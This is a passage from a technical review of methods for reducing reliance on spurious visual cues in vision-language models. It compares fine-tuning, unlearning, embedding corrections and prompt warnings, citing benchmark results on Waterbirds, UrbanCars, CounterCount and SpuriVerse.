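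Engineers can't rebalance LAION by group, so they usually try to debias the model during fine-tuning. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists as an open question how well this can work after large-scale pretraining.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, use CLIP itself to supply the missing labels. CLIP compares each training picture with captions such as "a photo of a bird in a forest" and "a photo of a bird on water", and the better match becomes the background label. On the group where these labels were least accurate, 72.0% were right, compared with 17.9% for labels from clustering the pictures. Training then weights each picture in group g in proportion to

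(1/N_g) × exp[η(1 − p̄_g)],

where N_g is the group's size, p̄_g is the average probability the model gives to the right answer there, and η is a setting. With η = 0, this is the 19-fold weighting of the bird example. With η = 1, and average probabilities of 0.9 in a large group and 0.3 in a small one, the ratio rises to about 35.

The "prompt" in prompt tuning is a short series of vectors placed before the class name, not a written instruction. Training adjusts these vectors while both of CLIP's networks stay frozen. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 43.2% for the original CLIP, 58.4% after ordinary prompt tuning and 86.5% after weighted prompt tuning. Group DRO with true labels reached 87.4%, so the errors in the inferred labels made little difference here. On hair colour, ordinary prompt tuning lowered worst-group accuracy from 82.9% to 23.9%, while the weighted version raised it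 to 88.4%. Someone still has to identify the background as the cue, but one sentence per background replaces thousands of labels.

*StarFT* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) is a fine-tuning method meant to keep CLIP from learning new misleading cues. A language model lists features that often mislead image classifiers, such as the background, and suggests phrases for them. The method adds these phrases to captions, as in "a photo of a cat in the mountains". The training loss penalizes any difference between how the original CLIP and the fine-tuned copy distribute their scores over these captions, leaving out those of the correct class. This limits what the copy can learn about mountains while still letting it learn about cats.

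After fine-tuning on ImageNet, without any Waterbirds training pictures, the model scored 40.2% on the worst group of Waterbirds. The original CLIP scored 25.9%, and the same fine-tuning without the penalty gave 21.5%. The worst-group score is still below the 50% that random guessing would give. Average accuracy rose from 87.1% to 90.1%. The cue phrases may matter less than the method's description suggests. On four altered versions of ImageNet, average accuracy was 60.6% without the penalty and 63.2% with the penalty on plain captions. It was 63.8% with random words added to the captions and 64.2% with the cue phrases added. Most of the gain on those tests came from keeping the model close to the original.

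An older method used words more directly. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, described the core feature instead of the cue. CLIP produces a heat map for each training picture, showing where it matches "a photo of a bird". The loss then adds a penalty at each pixel:

|change in the classifier's output when the pixel changes| × (1 − heat at that pixel).

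Training penalizes the classifier for being sensitive to the lake, but not for using the bird. The classifier never receives the phrase as input, so it needs no text after training.

In the most informative test, the choice of phrases determined which task the classifier learned better. Bird and background always agreed in the training set, so the labels could not show which of the two to learn. With phrases about birds, worst-group accuracy on the bird task was about 15 points higher than with the best alternative method. The researchers then kept the same pictures and changed the phrases to "landscape", "nature scene" and "outdoor scene". The new classifier's worst-group accuracy at naming the background was 80.2%, compared with 72.9% without any phrases.

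The method works only when the cue and the core feature occupy different pixels. It can separate a bird from a lake, but Petryk and colleagues point out that it couldn't separate age from race in a photograph of a face.

### Unlearning in generative models

*Unlearning* is training that makes chosen answers less likely while preserving others. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) uses it to stop generative models from reporting objects that only the surroundings suggest. Its method, PURGE, takes questions such as "Is there a boat in the image?" and builds two sets of examples, a *retain set* with answers to keep and a *forget set* with answers to suppress.

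PURGE has three ways of choosing its training examples. PURGE-M, the version with the best results on most tests, uses the SpurLens search to find each object's strongest cue, such as water for boats. Boats without water go into the retain set, and water without boats goes into the forget set. Photographs with both or neither are not used. PURGE-D edits the pictures. It retains boats with the background blanked out and suppresses "yes" for backgrounds with the boat blanked out. It also trains on extra photographs without boats, with "no" as the answer. PURGE-H tests the model on each photograph and on a copy with the boat erased, then sorts the examples by whether the model answered correctly.

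The loss is the usual training loss, called the retain loss, plus λ times a forget loss. The simplest forget loss is the average of ln P, where P is the probability the model gives to the answer to suppress. Minimising it makes that answer less likely, but ln P has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering the loss by pushing P towards zero. This may damage the rest of the model.

The version that usually worked best, *negative preference optimisation*, compares P with P₀, the original model's probability for the same answer:

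forget loss = (2/β) × average of ln(1 + (P/P₀)^β).

This loss can't fall below zero. With β = 0.1, the value used, cutting P to a tenth of P₀ lowers the loss by 2.17, and another tenfold cut lowers it by 1.91. The simple version falls by 2.30 each time. The incentive to reduce P weakens only gradually as the unwanted answer becomes rarer.

The researchers drew about 40,000 candidate examples from COCO's training photographs, covering all 80 of its object types. Each version of PURGE trained on about 8,000 retain and 8,000 forget examples. Training changed small adapters in the language model (LoRA with r = 8) and, in two of the three models, the projector, which converts the image network's output into input for the language model. The image network stayed frozen. Building the sets on two H100 processors took four to 17 hours, and PURGE-M took the longest.

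These are the results for PURGE-M, before and after retraining:

| Test | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object questions, all four groups | 54.4% → 77.5% | 62.7% → 82.9% | 59.8% → 77.2% |
| Object questions, worst group | 32.0% → 60.1% | 46.3% → 62.8% | 47.5% → 59.2% |
| Captions that mention an absent object (lower is better) | 41.2% → 11.3% | 32.4% → 9.6% | 36.2% → 20.7% |
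| MM-SpuBench, multiple-choice questions with misleading cues | 59.7% → 71.9% | 73.8% → 88.7% | 60.1% → 64.3% |

The four groups differ in whether the object is present and whether the cue is present. For LLaVA on MM-SpuBench, the paper reports accuracy after retraining as 71.9% in its main comparison but 78.3% elsewhere. The higher figure reflects 464 wrong answers that became right and only 18 of 1,433 right answers that became wrong. The main results come from single runs, though three repeated runs with half the data differed by about one point or less.

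The models clearly became better at these tests. It is less clear that they came to rely less on the cue. A separate measurement on COCO training photographs gives LLaVA's accuracy in each group:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Object and cue | 60% | 83% |
| Object only | 52% | 77% |
| Cue only | 32% | 59% |
| Neither | 45% | 70% |

All four groups improved by similar amounts. Before retraining, LLaVA's error rate was 13 points higher on photographs with only the cue than on photographs with neither. Afterwards, it was 11 points higher. The difference stayed at 12 points for Qwen3-VL and fell from 11 to 10 for Qwen3.5. These groups contain different photographs, so the comparison is weaker than one with edited pairs. Still, the result looks more like a general improvement at answering questions about objects than the removal of a particular association.

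The generative experiments don't include a control model trained equally long on ordinary data. The closest comparison is a test with CLIP on Waterbirds. The original model scored 44.9% on the worst group, ordinary fine-tuning on the Waterbirds-derived data gave 77.1%, and PURGE-M gave 79.6%. Fine-tuning alone therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain on the worst group. Unlearning did more for average accuracy, which was 90.9% instead of 81.3%.

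In another test, photographs showed the cue without the object, and the share of false "yes" answers fell from 56–65% to 12–23%. The test had no control questions about unrelated objects, so this drop too may partly reflect a better general ability to say "no".

Some of the starting scores are also odd. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects, the original LLaVA scored 67.2% when the absent objects were random and 77.6% when they were objects that usually accompany the ones in the picture, which should be harder. Both Qwen models also did best on the supposedly hardest questions. If the original models scored low for some reason unrelated to cues, such as how they phrased their answers, PURGE's gains on POPE would be overstated.

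The forget set can also contain mistakes. A separate object detector still found the supposedly erased object in about 20% of PURGE-H's edited pictures. If the detector was right, "yes" was the correct answer for those pictures, and the training may have suppressed it. The researchers inspected a tenth of the data and found no such errors, so the true rate is uncertain. For PURGE-M's forget set, which uses unedited photographs, the detector's results matched the intended contents 92% of the time.

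### Removing one cue can strengthen another

All of this deals with cues that someone has named or a program has found. Real pictures contain others, and the model may turn to those. Li and colleagues tested this on UrbanCars by giving several procedures labels for the background but not for the object beside the car. These accuracies follow from the gaps they report:

| | Like the training set | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
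|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.8% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 29.3% |
| Group DRO | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Equal-sized groups | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | 97.4% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |

Every procedure helped when the background was misleading but did harm when only the object was misleading. With labels for the object alone, the pattern reversed. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, because correcting for one misleading cue made the other more harmful.

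Yet accuracy rose in every case when both cues were misleading, which is hard to explain if the model had simply swapped one cue for the other. In a reply to the study, Alavi offers an explanation based on a simplified linear model. Each feature adds a fixed amount of evidence for or against the right answer, and the model is right when the total is positive. Suppose the bird is worth 3, the background 4 and a watermark 2. Retraining that removes a cue sets its amount to zero.

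| | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue removed | 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 | 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 | 3 − 4 − 2 = −3 |
| Watermark removed | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Background removed | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

With the watermark gone, the model now gets pictures wrong when only the background misleads, because the background's weight hasn't changed and the watermark had helped outweigh it. The worst total has still improved, from −3 to −1, and Alavi proves that removing a cue never lowers worst-group accuracy in this linear model. An engineer doesn't have to remove every cue. In this example, removing the background is enough, because the bird then outweighs what is left.

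Experiments with photographs gave fairly similar results. In the version of Waterbirds with watermarks, removing the background cue lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Removing the watermark cue lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background cue removed, 85.8% with the watermark cue removed, and 98.2% with both removed.

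The theory is less exact for deep networks. In the cat-and-dog test, it predicted no change in accuracy on pictures where only the removed cues were misleading, but accuracy fell by 8.5 points. Removing cues can also do a lot of harm. In a version with eight cues, removing four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only some of the other four were misleading.

Higher accuracy on the worst group is therefore of little value if accuracy falls on the common groups. In the UrbanCars training set, pictures with only an unusual object are 19 times as frequent as pictures with both cues unusual. If the model sees the same mix in use, the fall from 86.5% to 69.1% on the first group under group DRO matters far more than the rise from 29.3% to 39.5% on the second. An engineer who removes one cue should measure reliance on the others again and report accuracy for each group separately.

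If the cues are known, removing them together avoids much of the problem. With labels for both cues, group DRO reached 75.2% accuracy on the UrbanCars pictures where both were unusual. Li and colleagues instead trained several last layers without cue labels, each on pictures with one type of edit. A small classifier estimates which type of edit a new picture resembles and weights the layers accordingly. This method reached 90.8% on the same group and 96.7% on pictures like those in the training set.

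There is little evidence of this kind for generative models. The main PURGE results don't show whether suppressing one cue for an object strengthens another. *MiMu* (2025) describes a method for reducing several cues at once in transformers, but it also leaves the effects of interactions between cues to future work.

Adding more data of the same kind never removes the need to know something about the cue. Alavi notes that two different causal processes can produce identical training data but differ in which feature will remain reliable.

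### The same change for every question

Retraining also commits every later user to the same choice of features. In Alavi's cat-and-dog test, standard training gave 99.2% accuracy on new pictures like the training set and 0% on the worst group. Removing all four cues raised accuracy on the worst group to 70.9%, but a model can reach only about 73% using the animals alone. A user whose pictures always contain the familiar cues would therefore lose about 26 points, while someone who expects the cues to change would much prefer the retrained model.

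The same conflict can arise between two questions about one picture. After retraining with PURGE-D, which blanks out either the object or its surroundings, LLaVA's score on questions about relations between objects fell from 69.6 to 57.2. Those questions need both parts of the picture. PURGE-M, which uses whole photographs, raised the score to 78.4, so the loss is avoidable. But the test questions are mostly about objects, and none is about where a photograph was taken, so they can't show whether the models became worse at using a background when it is the evidence. Fine-tuning of the kind reported in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* also lowers ordinary accuracy.

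If an adapter contains the whole change, setting its gate to zero restores the old behaviour. Someone still has to decide which version should answer each question.

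## Telling an unmodified model to ignore the cue

Unlike retraining, an instruction doesn't commit every user to the same choice of features. But it works only if it changes which evidence the model uses, and in most experiments so far it has changed this only slightly.

### How an instruction reaches the answer

A generative multimodal model converts its input into a sequence of tokens, each representing a piece of text or a patch of the image. In every layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. If the instruction comes after the image, the instruction's tokens can receive information from the image before the model starts its answer.

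In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens at those tokens. They gave models a picture and a text that supported different answers, with an instruction to use one of them. For example, the picture might show a red bus while the text describes a blue one, and the instruction might be to give the colour in the picture.

The researchers used a knockout method. They stopped one group of tokens from attending to another, across all the heads in three neighbouring layers, and measured how the model's probabilities changed:

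effect = (sign of the change in the instructed answer's probability) × KL(P ‖ P̃).

P is the distribution over the competing answers before the cut, and P̃ is the distribution after it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. If a cut lowers the probability of "red" from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises "blue" from 0.1 to 0.4, the effect is −0.23. A large negative number means the model was using the blocked route to follow the instruction.

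In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, blocking the direct route from the picture to the answer made little difference, but blocking the route from the picture to the instruction moved the models strongly towards the wrong source. Blocking the route to a neighbouring sentence about the format, such as a request for a single word, had almost no effect. That sentence was just as close to the answer, so the instruction's position doesn't explain the result.

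The early layers seem to gather evidence without choosing between the sources. Zhang and colleagues applied the model's output layer to the instruction's tokens at each stage to see which source's answer scored higher. On questions the model answered as instructed, the instructed answer scored higher only about half the time in the early layers, but more than 95% of the time in the later ones. When the model didn't follow the instruction, the other source's answer scored higher in the later layers, but attention still tended to favour the source named in the instruction. This suggests that the instruction had an effect but other parts of the network outweighed it.

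A few heads in the later layers largely determine which answer the model gives. Zhang and colleagues ranked the heads by how much each favoured the instructed answer and blocked the top 40, about 5% of all the heads in the model. On questions the model had answered from the text as instructed, this reduced its success rate by about 60 percentage points. Blocking 40 random heads had very little effect. With 30 of the top heads blocked, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 68.3% to 66.9%, and its score at reading text in images hardly changed. The general tests stopped at 30 blocked heads, so they don't show whether blocking 40 is equally harmless.

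Amplifying the heads had the opposite effect. The researchers took questions that the model had answered from the wrong source and multiplied the output of the top 30 heads. This corrected up to about 60% of the failures, although multiplying by too much damaged the model's language. A user who types an instruction cannot adjust the heads, but the result shows that the model already had the information it needed in many of the cases where it failed to follow the instruction.

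Choosing between a picture and a text is a coarser task than ignoring a background, because the picture and the text reach the model as separate groups of tokens. The bird and the lake are in the same image, and the image network mixes information from neighbouring patches before the language model combines them with the instruction. The experiment therefore shows how an instruction could work, but not whether an instruction to ignore a background will.

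### What warnings have achieved

Hosseini and colleagues tested several prompts on the cues that SpurLens had found. In one, they gave the model a general warning. They asked it to describe all the objects and pay attention to key details, and added, "Be mindful of misleading background features, but do not ignore real objects." A longer version also listed suspected cues. In another prompt, they warned only about the strongest cue, explaining, for instance, that a road doesn't necessarily mean there is a fire hydrant and that a missing road doesn't rule one out. They also tried a prompt with no warning, which had the model describe the most prominent objects before answering the question.

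The first number in each cell of this table is how often the model reported an absent object when the cue was present. The second is how often it found a present object when the cue was absent.

| Prompt | Qwen2-VL | Llama-3.2 | LLaVA-v1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 9.5% / 91.9% | 11.0% / 84.7% | 12.5% / 85.2% |
| General warning | 16.4% / 89.3% | 15.1% / 87.0% | 24.6% / 91.2% |
| General warning with a list of cues | 5.5% / 85.9% | 4.8% / 63.2% | 11.1% / 81.2% |
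| Strongest cue named | 4.8% / 88.9% | 10.3% / 85.6% | 9.5% / 82.7% |
| Description first, no warning | 4.0% / 82.3% | 7.6% / 84.4% | 5.6% / 72.0% |

The general warning made false reports more common in all three models. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that asking a model to focus on key details may make it rely more on cues.

Adding the list of cues to the same warning cut false reports by 10 to 14 points, but the models also found fewer of the objects that were there. Llama-3.2 missed more than a third of these objects when the cue was absent, and more than a quarter even when it was present. The list seems to have made the models more likely to say "no" in general, rather than better at telling a hydrant from a street.

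Naming only the strongest cue worked best for Qwen2-VL. Its false reports roughly halved, and the difference in false reports between photographs with and without the cue fell from 8.3 to 4.0 points. For Llama-3.2, that difference barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.3 points. The difference in how often the models found real objects with and without the cue grew slightly for Qwen2-VL and LLaVA. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that naming the cue doesn't meaningfully help, which is fair for the three models together. The prompt even had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers identified each strongest cue on the same photographs they used for the test.

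The prompt without a warning reduced false reports more than naming the cue did in all three models. Some of the improvement from naming the cue may therefore have come from changing the prompt rather than from what it said about the cue.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested a warning on pictures of familiar things with an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. The ears are the core feature, and the rest of the rabbit is the misleading cue because rabbits nearly always have two ears. The researchers generated 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures and checked them by hand. Sixteen generative models picked the count from four options. They averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, where 39.1% of their answers were the usual count.

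The warning was "Some images are digitally altered, so counts may be unrealistic", followed by the order "Count only what you actually see." The models' average accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 4.3 points to 53.8%, and they gave the usual count 4.8 points less often. People scored 97.8% with the warning and 97.5% without it. The warning closed about a tenth of the gap between the models' accuracy on ordinary and altered pictures. It had little effect on their accuracy on ordinary pictures.

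In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) found even smaller gains. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on altered pictures, including an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe, a puma with five legs and a chessboard with a missing piece. All five models answered every question correctly on a small set of unaltered pictures, but they averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered ones.

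The researchers added the instruction "Do not assume from prior knowledge" and told the models to answer "only based on what is visible in the image". Average accuracy rose to 18.92%, with gains of 0.4 points for o3 and 3.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to double-check their answers, without mentioning prior knowledge, raised the average to 19.75%. As with SpurLens, a prompt that didn't mention the cue worked at least as well as one that did.

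Removing the background from the pictures raised accuracy by 21 points, to 38.14%, whereas telling the models to rely on what was visible raised it by only 2. The background was clearly contributing to the errors.

Alzahrani and colleagues got a much smaller gain, 4.3 points, when they blurred everything except the parts to be counted. Their warning produced the same gain. Blurring may not fully hide the subject, since a leg or feather left sharp can still reveal that it is a bird. Some of Vo and colleagues' edits changed the picture more drastically, and the two studies' pictures also differ in difficulty.

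Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, asked models to name a dish, garment or musical instrument and its country of origin, then added the flag or a landmark of another country to the image. With a small flag pasted into the corner, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the country fell from 44.9% to between 8% and 15%, depending on how they chose the other country. About 94% of its wrong answers named the flag's country. GPT-5's accuracy, at its highest reasoning setting, fell from 66.7% to between 49% and 63%.

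The original question already asked about the object, not the scene. Irawan and colleagues removed words that seemed to draw the model's attention to the flag and added "Please identify based on the object itself, not from surrounding cues." This often moved attention back to the object and sometimes corrected the answer. In other cases the confusion remained, and for one garment a right answer became wrong. The researchers give examples but no overall accuracy for the new wording. Because they removed and added words at the same time, the examples can't show which change helped.

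These experiments give little evidence of how much a directive would help the strongest current models. The newest commercial models tested were GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, which Alzahrani and colleagues ran with reasoning switched off. Without the warning, Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% on ordinary pictures and 47.5% on altered ones, below two of the open-weight models. Vo and colleagues also tested GPT-5, but without the directive, and it scored 30.72% on their altered pictures. The GPT-6 result described earlier shows that misleading cues can still affect a newer model.

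Reasoning may help somewhat. When Alzahrani and colleagues turned it on for four open-weight models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of 3.8 points, about as much as with the warning. In Vo and colleagues' data, accuracy on some of the questions rose with the length of the reasoning to about 40%, then declined. The models chose how long to reason, so part of that decline may be because they reasoned longer about harder pictures.

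### Where the right evidence gets lost

An instruction to ignore the cue can fail because the model never extracted the right evidence from the image, or because it extracted the evidence but didn't use it. Better wording can help only in the second case.

Vo and colleagues found a clear case of unused evidence in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small generative model. A simple classifier trained on the output of its image network distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.26% accuracy. The complete model scored 49.71%, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for almost every animal. A classifier trained on the last layer of the language model still reached 89.08%, so most of the information about the extra leg was still present in that layer. The model may not have been able to use it easily, though, because the classifiers learned this one distinction from about 5,600 pictures,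 and an instruction provides no such training.

Alzahrani and colleagues found that each image patch showing the relevant parts received 35.2% more attention when Qwen3-VL-8B counted correctly than when it counted incorrectly. In Gemma-3-4B, the difference was 19.6%. They then increased the attention to those patches directly, using boxes that marked their locations. Average accuracy across 14 open-weight models rose by only 3.3 points, even though the researchers tried 12 settings for each model and kept the best. Given so small a gain, it isn't surprising that a sentence about those parts doesn't help more.

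Some of the reliance on SpurLens's cues may arise in the image network, before the language model. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise objects from the output of Qwen2-VL's image network alone. The classifiers recognised objects 8.2 points more often in the photographs with the strongest cues than in those with the weakest, compared with 5.8 points for the complete model. The image network doesn't receive the user's instruction, so any reliance already present in its output is harder to undo with an instruction.

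This comparison is weaker than it looks because the classifiers learned from photographs in which objects and cues usually appeared together, so they could have picked up the reliance from those photographs. The sizes of the gaps for individual objects also matched only moderately between the classifiers and the complete model, with a rank correlation of 0.48. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the image network is partly responsible, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

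In *CounterCount*, the models also gave the usual count more often for pictures with missing parts (64% to 67%) than for those with extra parts (22% to 36%). The model can find an extra ear in the picture but has nothing to look at when a leg is missing. An instruction to rely on what is visible may therefore be least useful for noticing that something is absent, as in the earlier example of the missing fire extinguisher. This is only a guess, because *CounterCount* doesn't report the warning's effect separately for the two kinds of picture.

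### Choosing the words

The clearest success for a directive so far is on Waterbirds, where Roder and Schweighofer told Qwen3-VL to ignore the background. The task suited a directive because the bird and the background occupy separate parts of the picture, the bird is usually large enough to recognise, and "background" describes the cue completely. A directive to carefully count the stripes on a logo is much harder to follow, because the model is already poor at counting them.

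Naming the cue is not reliably better than a general warning. In Hosseini and colleagues' experiment, naming the cues reduced false reports, but partly by making the models more reluctant to report anything. A general warning made results worse in that experiment and slightly better in *CounterCount*. Hosseini and colleagues' general warning mentioned misleading backgrounds and asked for a description of all the objects, while the one in *CounterCount* said that the picture might be altered and gave a specific task.

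Mentioning the subject may strengthen the association. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name at the top of each picture, for example "Adidas" above a logo with four stripes, average accuracy fell from 17.05% to 12.56%. But when Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the subjects' names in their questions with general terms, such as "animal" for "parrot", they found almost no change. Recognising the parrot in the picture was apparently enough for the models to give the usual count. Neither experiment tested an instruction that names a cue and tells the model to ignore it.

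It is also unclear whether a directive should say what to use or what to ignore. The prompt that named the strongest cue only told the model what not to conclude from it. The warning in *CounterCount* mainly said what to count, while the directives of Vo and colleagues and of Irawan and colleagues did both. These results aren't comparable because the models, pictures and questions all differed. A proper test would give the same model each type of wording, and an irrelevant sentence of the same length, on the same edited pairs.

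Zhang and colleagues' work gives a weak reason to tell the model which evidence to use as well as which to ignore. The instruction in their experiments named the source for the answer, and the later layers could then favour that source. "Ignore the sign" leaves the model to find other evidence. Until someone tests the difference, a sensible default seems to be "Answer only from whether the extinguisher itself is visible, and ignore signs", which names both the evidence to use and the cue to ignore.

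Worked examples can have a larger effect than instructions, but what the model learns from them is less clear. Vo and colleagues showed two models a normal animal with four legs and an altered one with five, each with its leg count stated, before asking about a new animal. They then told the models that someone had verified the labels. Finally, they added "HINT: This is an animal with an unusual number of legs." to the question. All the test animals had an extra leg.

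| Prompt | o4-mini: correct | o4-mini: usual count | GPT-4.1: correct | GPT-4.1: usual count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.2% | 97.3% | 9.5% | 79.7% |
| Two examples | 1.8% | 80.5% | 25.3% | 70.7% |
| Two examples, labels verified | 2.6% | 77.9% | 23.8% | 72.5% |
| Verified examples and hint | 8.3% | 13.0% | 60.8% | 30.4% |

The examples helped GPT-4.1 considerably and o4-mini hardly at all. Some of o4-mini's answers raised doubts about whether the labels were right, and telling it that they had been verified made little difference. The model rejected true information because it conflicted with the model's own predictions, which is a different problem from ignoring a directive.

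The hint changed o4-mini's answers but made few of them correct. The share of answers giving the usual count fell from 97.3% to 13.0%, but only 8.3% of answers were correct with the hint, and about 79% were other wrong numbers. Measuring only how often the model gave the usual count would have made the hint look very successful, so tests of a directive should count correct answers as well as answers that follow the cue.

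Some of the gain behind GPT-4.1's 60.8% may reflect copying rather than more careful counting. The researchers varied the species in the examples, but the altered example always had five legs. Of the 91 test animals, 68 were mammals with five legs and 23 were birds with three, so a model that always copied "five" would have scored about 75%.

The hint also includes the fact that this particular picture is unusual, which a user wouldn't normally know. Adding it to every question might push the model away from the right answer on normal animals, and this experiment doesn't include any. A fairer experiment would use examples with several different leg counts and test the model on a mix of ordinary and altered pictures. That would show whether the model learns from the examples to look more carefully or merely to expect five legs.

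More elaborate procedures did not solve the problem either. Vo and colleagues asked the models to locate the parts before counting them, but this brought no significant improvement. They also gave o4-mini tools for cropping and enlarging pictures, but it used them on only 29.66% of the questions, and its accuracy reached 25.08%. An instruction to inspect a detail helps little if the model is confident enough to answer without inspecting it.

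### Contrastive models need a different correction

CLIP can't follow an instruction, and rewording the instruction as part of a caption doesn't solve the problem. If a user adds "not over water" to a caption, "water" still contributes to the caption's vector. For the phrase to work, "not" would have to reverse that contribution, and CLIP's training does little to teach it this because captions usually describe what is in a picture.

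In one test, CLIP scored 82% on affirmative statements about pictures and 3% on negated ones, which is far below chance. This suggests that CLIP matched the things named in a statement and largely ignored the negation, so a caption meant to exclude a lake could favour pictures that contain one.

Text can still guide a correction if a program uses it to change the vectors. TIE, which Lu and colleagues presented in 2025, moves each image's vector away from a direction that stands for the cue. The user describes the cue in a caption such as "a photo with a water background", and CLIP's text network turns this into a vector v, scaled to length 1. For an image vector h from a picture over water, the correction is

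h′ = h − m·v,

where m is the average of h·v over the pictures with a water background. The product h·v measures how far an image's vector points in the water direction. Pictures over land get a similar correction with a vector for land.

Suppose m is 0.20, and the "waterbird" caption has a product of 0.50 with the water vector while the "landbird" caption has 0.30. The correction then lowers every "waterbird" score by 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 and every "landbird" score by 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. With invented scores for two pictures over a lake:

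| | "Waterbird" | "Landbird" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker, before | 0.28 | 0.26 | Water bird |
| Woodpecker, after | 0.18 | 0.20 | Land bird |
| Duck, before | 0.31 | 0.25 | Water bird |
| Duck, after | 0.21 | 0.19 | Water bird |

The model's answer for the woodpecker picture is now right, and its answer for the duck picture hasn't changed. Rescaling h′ to length 1 would multiply both of a picture's scores by the same factor, so it wouldn't affect which caption scores higher.

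The method is limited because it makes the same correction to every picture over water, moving the comparison by 0.04 in favour of "landbird". "Waterbird" then wins only if it was ahead by more than 0.04 before the correction. A duck for which "waterbird" was ahead by only 0.03 would now be misclassified as a land bird. The correction compensates for the average advantage that a water background gives the "waterbird" caption, but it doesn't help CLIP recognise the bird.

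A good correction therefore depends on knowing each picture's background and describing it well. In a variant of TIE, CLIP infers the background by comparing the picture with captions, instead of needing a label. If CLIP inferred the wrong background, TIE would apply the wrong correction. Even an accurate description isn't always enough, as the earlier tests with car pictures showed for similar corrections.

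Like a directive, this correction leaves the model's weights unchanged. A program can apply it when the question is about the species and leave it out when the question is about the place. But someone has to build that choice into the program, because CLIP can't infer from a sentence which correction the user wants.

SAGE, another method for CLIP, tries different caption templates and selects those that separate the classes most clearly, without changing the image vectors. It needs no description of the cue, but this also means the user can't specify which cue to ignore.

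## Prompting and retraining compared on the same test

The results so far for prompts and for retraining come from different models, pictures and questions, so the sizes of their effects can't be compared directly. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* reports results for both on the same question set, SpuriVerse. On conflict cases, retraining helped far more than a warning in the prompt, but it made the models worse at ordinary questions.

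### Building SpuriVerse

The researchers started from real mistakes instead of a list of suspected cues. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from four existing test collections, and it answered 11,225 incorrectly. They then used GPT-4o to look for misleading features that could explain the errors. This left 1,717 candidates, of which human reviewers kept 194. In a typical case, someone holds an umbrella in visible sunshine and the model answers that it is raining.

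To check each suspected cue, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. An image generator made ten pictures from each description. The researchers kept a question if at least one of three models was right at least 30 percentage points more often without the cue. This left 124 questions, each with its own cue.

Ten pictures per description is a small sample, so some of the 124 cues may have passed by luck, although the human review makes this less likely. If a cue had no effect and each model had an independent 50% chance of being right on every picture, at least one of the three models would still show a 30-point gap about 35% of the time.

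The test has 124 original conflict cases and 1,240 generated ones. For comparison, the researchers drew 1,240 ordinary cases at random from the same four collections. In 37% of the original cases, the cue is the most prominent thing in the picture, such as a person jumping in the centre when the question is about someone sitting in the corner. In another 33%, it is an object that usually accompanies the wrong answer, such as ski poles carried by someone who is walking.

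On the original conflict cases, all 15 models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. The reasoning model o3 scored 29.0% on them and 85.5% on ordinary cases. The researchers had selected questions with a wrong option that models tend to pick, which makes scores below chance less surprising.

### Results for the warning and for fine-tuning

The warning began, "Be aware that there may be some spurious features in the image". In it, the researchers told the model to describe those features and then answer without using them, but they didn't name the cue. They compared this prompt with two others, one allowing only the letter of the answer and one requesting step-by-step reasoning.

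| Model and prompt | Original conflict cases | Generated conflict cases | Ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, letter only | 16.1% | 42.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 25.0% | 48.4% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o, warning | 41.9% | 58.1% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, letter only | 35.5% | 29.8% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, step by step | 33.1% | 38.2% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, warning | 50.0% | 52.5% | 69.4% |
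| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, letter only | 37.9% | 41.8% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, step by step | 37.9% | 48.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, warning | 51.6% | 56.9% | 72.2% |

The step-by-step prompt is the better control because, like the warning, it lets the model write before answering. The warning gained 14 to 17 points over this control on the original cases, so most of the improvement seems to come from the warning's content. These gains are much larger than those from the warnings in the previous section. By contrast, a similar prompt from Rahimiakbar and colleagues did not reliably reduce errors.

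The researchers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen with adapters on about 70% of the cues and tested them on another 20%, so none of the test cues had appeared in training. Each figure below is an average over five splits of the cues.

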